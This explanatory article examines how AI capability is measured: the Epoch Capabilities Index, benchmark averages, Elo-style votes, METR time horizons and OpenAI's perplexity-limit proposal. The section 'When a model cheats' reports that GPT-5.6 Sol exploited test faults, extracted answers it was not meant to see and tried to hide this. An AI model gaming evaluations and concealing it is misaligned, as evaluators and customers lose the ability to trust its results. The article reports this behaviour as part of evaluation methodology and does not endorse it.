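According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. By that rule, the 23.8-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to a 27-fold increase in time horizon, close to the measured 25-fold increase. This agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence, since the rule came from models of the same period.

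The frontier has since moved past Astra. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page *GPT-5 mini*, which ranks that model among the 242 it tracks, gave a best score of 173 but did not name the leader. GPT-6.2 Astra is one obvious candidate, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents another. The best score was 23 points above GPT-5's after about 15 months, a gain almost as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

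Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In September, GPT-5.2 had 153.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 150.0. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, they have 155 and 152. A fair comparison takes both scores from the same edition, so subtracting Astra's 166 from 173 doesn't show that the frontier rose seven points in two months. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's use of the index to test for acceleration and to Anthropic's internal version, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says isn't directly comparable with the public one.

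### Why gaps are less certain than rankings

A scale can put models in the right order and still get the distances between them wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides an example in its study of how fast AI services are getting cheaper for a given level of quality. Zhu built a capability scale much like the ECI from 4,605 scores, with ten benchmarks linking the older models to the newer ones. He could test nine of the ten for signs of contamination. On six of those nine, newer and older models performed differently even after allowing for their overall capability, which is a possible sign of contamination.

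Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But under two of his three ways of handling measurement error, the part of the price fall that he attributes to rising capability roughly halved. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been zero. This suggests that the credible interval leaves out an important uncertainty, because it takes the choice of linking benchmarks as given. It doesn't mean that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is really half as large, since Zhu's scale is not the ECI and his result concerns prices.

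The choice of benchmarks also affects the result in other ways. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions were the same. Their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also suspect that the scale overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well enough on them to allow a precise estimate. Some developers may train specifically for popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more. The gap between open and closed models could then be larger than the index shows.

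Developers may also publish only their better results. Epoch AI limits this bias by running many tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones.

### One capability or several

The equation implies that a more capable model should have a higher expected score than a less capable one on every benchmark. Astra and Claude Fable 5 don't fit this pattern. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, Astra scored 57.7% and Fable 5 scored 42.0%, according to the software company Vellum. Astra also led on FrontierMath's Tier 4 with 97.6%, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Fable 5's score as 88%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Fable 5 led by 63.8% to 57.2% when both could use tools, according to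 results OpenAI published. Different test settings may explain part of the reversal, but a scale with only one dimension has to treat the rest as noise.

Ho and colleagues checked how much this matters by comparing their predictions with the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variation between models on average, which is good for such a simple method. But the errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that includes images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

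Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of scores on which models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences. The first corresponded roughly to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because models that scored high on it were good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models were in 2025. The label soon became outdated. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 and that Fable 5 then beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points. The second dimension described what Anthropic's models were good at in 2025, which a company can change within a year.

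Separate scores for each field are a practical compromise. Epoch AI calculates versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and puts them on the same scale as the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol show why this conversion is necessary. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 to Sol's 83.0%, which is about 8 times the odds of success. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 57.7% to Sol's 37.3%, or 2.3 times the odds. Astra may have improved much more in mathematics than in software, or Tier 4 may have a steeper slope, so that the same gain in capability changes the odds more. For a rise of four ECI points to explain both results, Tier 4 would need a slope of about 0.5, more than twice that of ARC-AGI. A larger gain in mathematics seems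 at least as plausible, although with a score so close to 100%, one more failure can change the odds a lot.

### Adding people to the scale

The single dimension fails more seriously when people are compared with models, because no single ranking of the tests by difficulty is right for both. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

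A group of researchers outside Epoch AI therefore extended the ECI to four skills, which they call fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). Each benchmark draws on the four skills in different proportions. If $\theta_{mk}$ is a test-taker's level of skill $k$ and $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on it, the expected score is

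$$g_b+(1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk}-d_b\Big)$$

where $d_b$ sets the difficulty and $g_b$ is the score from pure guessing, such as 25% on questions with four options. Because the skills add up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

How models compare with people depends heavily on the skill. In August 2026, the best models were probably above every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had just about reached the level of skilled generalists on agentic capabilities, and had probably passed the average person but not experts on fluid intelligence. Their lead in science reflects breadth of knowledge more than the ability to do research, because few people know every field these tests cover.

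This version predicted withheld scores far better than a single dimension did, so the extra skills capture something real. But only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation did not even identify the same skills, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is likely to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, putting the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence.

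The second assumption is reasonable for filling gaps in the data but awkward for measuring progress. It nudges each new model's estimate upwards before its scores are considered, so if a model has few scores, part of its apparent gain comes from the assumption. The ordinary ECI avoids this problem.

### Averages over a changing set of tests

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method: it averages a model's scores on a fixed set of tests. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the set consisted of ten tests of economically useful tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Because every model takes the same tests, the index doesn't require estimates of difficulties or slopes, and anyone can see which tests account for a gap between two models' scores.

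An average score becomes misleading when the set of tests changes. Suppose an index averages ten tests, and its publisher replaces one on which a model scores 95% with a harder one on which it scores 25%. The model's score on the index falls by 7 points, although the model hasn't changed.

OpenAI's Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index, then 53 on a newer version in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The company's page for Astra later showed 57. On version 4.1.1, Astra came fourth, behind three Claude models, and was only 0.3 points above Sol, another OpenAI model, which suggested almost no progress between the two. In the September version, Astra was six points above Sol, a clear gain.

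An index has to replace saturated tests to keep distinguishing between the best models, but that doesn't justify comparing scores across versions. As with the corrected FrontierMath, the fix is to rerun the older models on the new tests. Artificial Analysis does this for at least some tests, since its current results for office work include GPT-4o from November 2024. But reruns get expensive over many years, and very old models will score close to zero on everything. The ECI avoids these reruns by estimating how hard each test is.

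Refusals cause another problem for any scale built from benchmark scores. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, so Fable 5's score partly reflects the older model's answers. Some evaluators counted these answers because customers would receive them, which makes the score useful to buyers. Others tried to measure Fable 5 alone, which is more useful to someone who wants to know what the underlying model can do if the safeguards fail.

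### Ratings from pairwise votes

The third kind of scale needs no correct answers at all. On LMArena, a public website, a visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, much like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual chess scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

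This is the same S-shaped curve as before, with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. A model rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the votes. Models link each other just as tests do, so if A has been compared with B, and B with C, we can use the ratings to compare A with C.

Pairwise ratings have no fixed ceiling, and they cover open-ended work such as writing, which has no answer key. Their main weakness is that they measure which answer people prefer, even when both are wrong. Voters may favour a longer or more flattering answer, and most can't check a difficult proof. Adjusting the ratings for length and formatting can remove some of this bias, but it can't help voters spot errors they don't understand. Preference may be the right measure for someone choosing a chatbot, but it is a poor one for a government that wants to know whether a model can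 find software vulnerabilities.

Collecting enough votes is also expensive. The ECI excludes vote-based ratings because it needs scores between 0 and 1. Zhu uses LMArena only as a separate check on his capability scale.

These ratings also need an anchor, a model whose score is fixed, and changing the anchor can make progress look like decline. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gave that model a leading Elo rating of 1932 for office work. In *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Artificial Analysis' later version of the same test, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 leads with only 1866. The two scores are on different scales, because the later version fixes the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, and that model did not exist in June. On the usual chess formula, 1866 means that Opus 5.5 would beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. It does not show whether Opus 5.5 is better or worse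 than Fable 5.

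## Measuring capability by how long the work takes people

A ten-point gap on the ECI means little to someone who doesn't know the index. METR's time horizons use a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the same work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about three hours.

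A model's time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. In a long task, the later steps depend on the earlier ones, as when someone debugs a complex system and each fix reveals a new problem.

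### From human times to a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours instead of the five an ordinary average would give. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

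The first suite combined three sets of tasks to cover the whole range of task lengths. One set has 66 short software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. RE-Bench, at the other end, has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third set, HCAST, supplies many of the longer tasks. One eight-hour task in Lee's article is to speed up a tool for testing trades without breaking any of its functions.

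When a new model arrives, METR chooses a harness using a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(t)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $p(t)$ is the model's probability of success, $h$ is its 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The equation is the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The ECI has to infer difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures it separately by timing people.

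The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Odds of 80% are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so

$$t_{80}=h\times 2^{-1.386/\beta}$$

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of 289 minutes to 27 is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so the slope is

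$$\beta=\frac{1.386}{3.42}=0.405$$

Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.405}$, or about two-thirds. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, which gives

$$p(480\text{ min})=\sigma(-0.405\times 0.73)\approx 43\%$$

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a horizon of just under five hours should still complete more than 40% of the eight-hour tasks in a suite like METR's.

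GPT-5 had a steeper curve. METR put its horizons on the first suite at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed on the forum LessWrong. The last three columns below follow from the equation:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope | Success at 10 minutes | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.56 | 89% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.41 | 88% | 43% |

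The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Nearly all the measured gain was on long tasks. Someone who wanted short jobs done reliably would have noticed little difference.

A predicted success rate of 50% is also an average across tasks of that length, and the model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where running it again would have helped.

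### Doubling times

If a horizon grows from $h_1$ to $h_2$ over $T$ months, the doubling time is

$$d=\frac{T}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The choice of tasks and start date can change this estimate a lot.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-4's horizon went down and GPT-5's went up, which more than doubled the measured gain between them:

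| Suite | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suite | about 5.5 min | 137 min | 25-fold | 6.2 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.5 min | 214 min | 61-fold | 4.9 months |

Neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, so the two suites don't contradict each other, but comparing them shows how uncertain the gain was. METR also had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it accepts that changing the pool slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. The 61-fold figure is probably too high. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons, and some of them fell by up to 20%. If GPT-5's fell by that much and GPT-4's stayed the same, the gain would be about 49-fold.

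The trend's start date matters even more. With the January data, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a 40-hour working week from there would take 1.74 doublings, which models would complete in January 2027 on the slowest trend and in July 2026 on the fastest.

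Starting the trend line at a later date reveals a real change in pace sooner, but it leaves fewer models to fit and makes the result more sensitive to one unusual release. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, attributed the faster trend to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast.

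### How the suite ran out of long tasks

METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the model's horizon. If a model completed every task in the suite, any horizon well beyond the longest task would fit the results. So when models complete nearly every task, the estimated horizon can keep rising, but its confidence interval becomes extremely wide.

This began to happen in early 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The hardest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take about 30 hours, according to Lee, but there are very few of them. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that the central estimate, which he recalled as about 14.5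 hours, could have been 8 or 20 if a single task had been added or removed.

By May, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and a reliable average requires several successful attempts. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do such a task.

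METR's expenditure horizon is the budget above which a person becomes better value than an AI agent. It has no pass mark, so it has no obvious ceiling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and one contest can't represent a whole suite of tasks.

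### When a model cheats

METR found a different problem, cheating, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. The model exploited faults in the test software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

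An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Each choice has a drawback:

- **Failure** understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly.
- **Success** gives it credit for work it didn't do.
- **Leaving the run out** may seem neutral, but if the model cheats mainly on hard tasks, the remaining results come mostly from easy ones.

Sol's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The range is wide because the suite had few long tasks. A few successes on the hardest ones can flatten the curve enough that it crosses 50% far beyond any task METR has timed. The 270 hours is about nine times as long as the longest tasks in the suite.

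METR didn't consider any of the values reliable. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not much more capable than the best existing models. The most useful remedy for a capability estimate is to fix the loopholes and rerun the tasks, since rescoring can't show what the model would have done without the loopholes. The cheating is still worth reporting separately, because a customer would want to know about it.

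### The update of November 2026

METR updated its measurements on 20 November, two weeks after it published the investigation of AI progress at Anthropic described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended.

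Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both figures from The Information's coverage. They agree well with the earlier data. Growth at that rate from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would give about 46 hours for Astra in September. This is only a rough check, because the two measurements come from different task suites.

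Lee had calculated in April that models would reach week-long tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. According to the update, they got there in 2026, later than the 89-day trend implied but sooner than the long-run trend did. The slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons* had not appeared by then, though that forecast covers another year.

The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and any error in them affects the models' measured time horizons. If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, the best models' horizons could be too high by as much as one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress.

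Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, links this weakness to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

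The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results didn't surprise him. Two such tasks can show that a gap exists, but not how large it is in hours or whether it is closing. To find that out, METR would have to repeat them with several generations of models and learn how often its own researchers agree about what makes an evaluation useful.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

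Some critics reject human working time as a unit of capability. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed. His example is a program that has to match payments arriving from different time zones and currencies. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. People may spend much of that time writing out many fiddly rules, which a model can do in minutes. The model might fail completely at a subtle piece of reasoning that takes an expert half an hour.

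GPT-5's results partly support Marcus. It always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others, so human time doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for a model. But human time only has to track difficulty on average for the trend to be meaningful, and success does fall as tasks get longer. METR accepts that the numbers depend heavily on the type of work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

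The timings also depend on who does the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR's contractors also lacked an employee's background knowledge, so the timings probably overstate how long an expert in the job would take. METR therefore recommends comparing a model with a new hire or a freelancer.

These errors do more harm if they are proportionally larger for longer tasks. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the proportional gains between models and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that mainly affects long tasks would distort the trend. For instance, METR averages only successful attempts. If slower workers often give up on long tasks, the average covers mostly fast workers, so METR would understate the length of those tasks and the recent growth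 in horizons. Missing background knowledge could make METR overstate both if it slows people down more on long projects.

### Half the time is not reliable

A 50% success rate is enough when a user can easily check the result and try again, but it is a poor standard for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In the first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon at 99% success would be about seven seconds if the fitted curve held for tasks that short.

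Nobody should take that number literally, and it illustrates why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

METR publishes the 80% horizon as a partial answer and says that its trend is very similar to the 50% trend. In early 2026, however, readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon was growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, and some suspected that noise had inflated the 50% estimates. The next models made a stall in reliability look less likely. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's chart, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is roughly nine times the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, although the two estimates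 come from different task suites.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

The most serious objection is that the suite's tasks differ from real work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences. A computer can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

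METR doesn't dispute any of this. It found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic checks. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work. The judgement tasks in the November update are a first attempt to measure what the older suite left out.

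Developers' records of their own research provide a check from outside the suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated success rates of its coding agents on real research tasks:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Two points per month are very little to fit a curve to, but the October horizon is about 18 times shorter than the working week that METR found for Astra.

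Part of the gap arises because METR and OpenAI base task lengths on the working speeds of different people. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than the contractors METR timed. A task that counts as 40 hours in METR's suite might then count as four hours at OpenAI, which would explain most of the gap at 50% success.

The gap is harder to explain at the 80% success rate. Naam estimates that the horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

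Naam concludes that the famous charts are wrong about the real world. OpenAI's figures support his view of how reliable agents are, but not the idea that progress in real work has been slow in every area. On the rough fit above, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace. OpenAI's agents are quickly getting better at long research tasks that they used to fail, but they still get short tasks wrong too often for researchers to stop checking their work.

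## Measuring the base model by prediction loss and compute

Benchmarks and time horizons test a finished model in a harness. A developer can also test the base model on its own by measuring its prediction loss, which is lower when the model better predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers have tracked this loss internally for years, because pretraining consists of reducing it, but they usually keep it secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its figures for models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that the whole industry use the measure to set shared limits on development.

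### How log-perplexity works

At each point in a text, a base model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity uses only the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. If $p_i$ is that probability for the $i$th of $N$ tokens, then

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Researchers also call $L$ the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. As Raschka explains, perplexity itself is $e^L$, and lower values mean better predictions.

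Suppose a model reads a line of code and gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Its loss is

$$L=\frac{0.22+0.69+2.30}{3}=1.07$$

The perplexity is $e^{1.07}$, or 2.9, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.9 equally likely tokens. The reciprocal, $e^{-1.07}$ or 0.34, is the geometric mean of the three probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

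The worst prediction accounts for more than 70% of the loss in this example. Doubling its probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the loss by 0.23, while raising the easy prediction from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower it by only 0.04. Many tokens in a computer program, such as closing brackets, are easy to predict. To lower its loss further, a model that already predicts those tokens well has to improve on the harder ones, some of which depend on what the programmer was trying to do. This is the main reason to think a small fall in loss can reflect a real gain in understanding.

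### What OpenAI published

OpenAI measured its base models on what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. It doesn't state the base of the logarithm, which affects what the numbers mean:

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability, natural log | Typical probability, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
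| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.76 | 47% | 59% |
| Unreleased model | 0.73 | 48% | 60% |

Natural logarithms are the much more likely choice, because OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which standard training software computes with natural logarithms.

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the seemingly modest rise from 40% to 47% over more than three years makes a large difference over a long passage. Over 100 tokens, the loss difference of 0.15 per token becomes a factor of $e^{15}$, so GPT-6.2 would typically give the correct passage a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 would.

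Most of this improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka takes the chart as evidence that pretraining isn't plateauing. That is a fair reading of 2026, but the chart also shows a near-plateau for most of the preceding three years.

### Pachocki's argument for a shared limit

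Jakub Pachocki bases his case on the idea that new abilities come mainly from better prediction. In his account, GPT-3.5 at 0.99 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 at 0.91 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to train models specifically for it. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model at about 0.76.

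Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, although he doesn't know what they will be. Getting from GPT-6.2's 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the pace since February, or almost three years at the earlier pace. He also thinks AI systems could start making fundamental discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, much as they did in mathematics, and that research on monitoring them probably wouldn't keep up.

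Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. His example of an advance that would be sufficient is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the 0.68–0.70 range is an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling. Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal also leaves open how to measure the monitoring milestone and who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

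Loss does have real advantages for this purpose. A developer can measure it before post-training, so it could give a warning before anyone has worked out what the model can do. It also covers models from very different periods. GPT-2 would fail nearly every modern benchmark, but it can still predict text. (Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and suggests using general text for such old models.)

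TheZvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wasn't sure it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to be a large part of what is speeding up AI research.

### Does lower loss explain the new abilities?

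OpenAI's own models challenge Pachocki's argument. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5.2 scored about 27 points higher on the ECI. TheZvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 make an even cleaner comparison, because their losses were similar even though GPT-5.5 came out 14 months later. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5.5 scored 8.6 ECI points above GPT-5. A limit based only on loss would have treated GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as roughly equal.

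The relationship is also loose in 2026, when the loss did fall quickly. The ECI rose by about 13 points in the nine months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 17 points a year. That is a little faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, but far less than seven times faster.

Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity, but in his view those abilities were already latent in the base model, which would explain the flat years. GPT-4 would then have had latent reasoning abilities in 2023, and OpenAI needed time to bring them out. He may well be right, but this makes the theory very hard to refute, because any new ability can be attributed to a lower loss or, if the loss is flat, to a latent ability. A real test would apply the same post-training to several base models with different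 losses and see which abilities each of them gains.

Without such a test, the ladder of abilities shows mainly that loss and abilities improved over the same years. TheZvi makes this point about the mathematical breakthroughs, which came while nearly everything about the models was improving. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had forecast which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki largely concedes this. A falling loss therefore gives policymakers a reason to test a new model more broadly, but it doesn't help them decide whether to look first at cybersecurity, biology or something else.

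### Confidence, accuracy and the unknown floor

PYMNTS also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. The PYMNTS report doesn't name their work, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by Petar Veličković and others, makes this argument mathematically. The paper came out ten months before OpenAI's proposal, so it wasn't written in reply.

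One of its results is that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because it also rewards well-judged confidence. Suppose model A answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9. Model B answers 92% correctly but always gives its choice 0.99. Their losses are

$$L_A=-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.33$$

$$L_B=-0.92\ln 0.99-0.08\ln 0.01=0.38$$

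Model B is more accurate than model A but has a higher loss, because it assigns such high probability to its wrong predictions. It would have to get just over 93% of its predictions right to have a lower loss than model A.

This is a good reason not to rank two closely matched models by loss. It is a weaker objection to the long-run trend, because overconfidence on a fixed body of code would raise the loss, and OpenAI's loss has fallen. Pachocki also doesn't claim that perplexity measures performance on any particular task.

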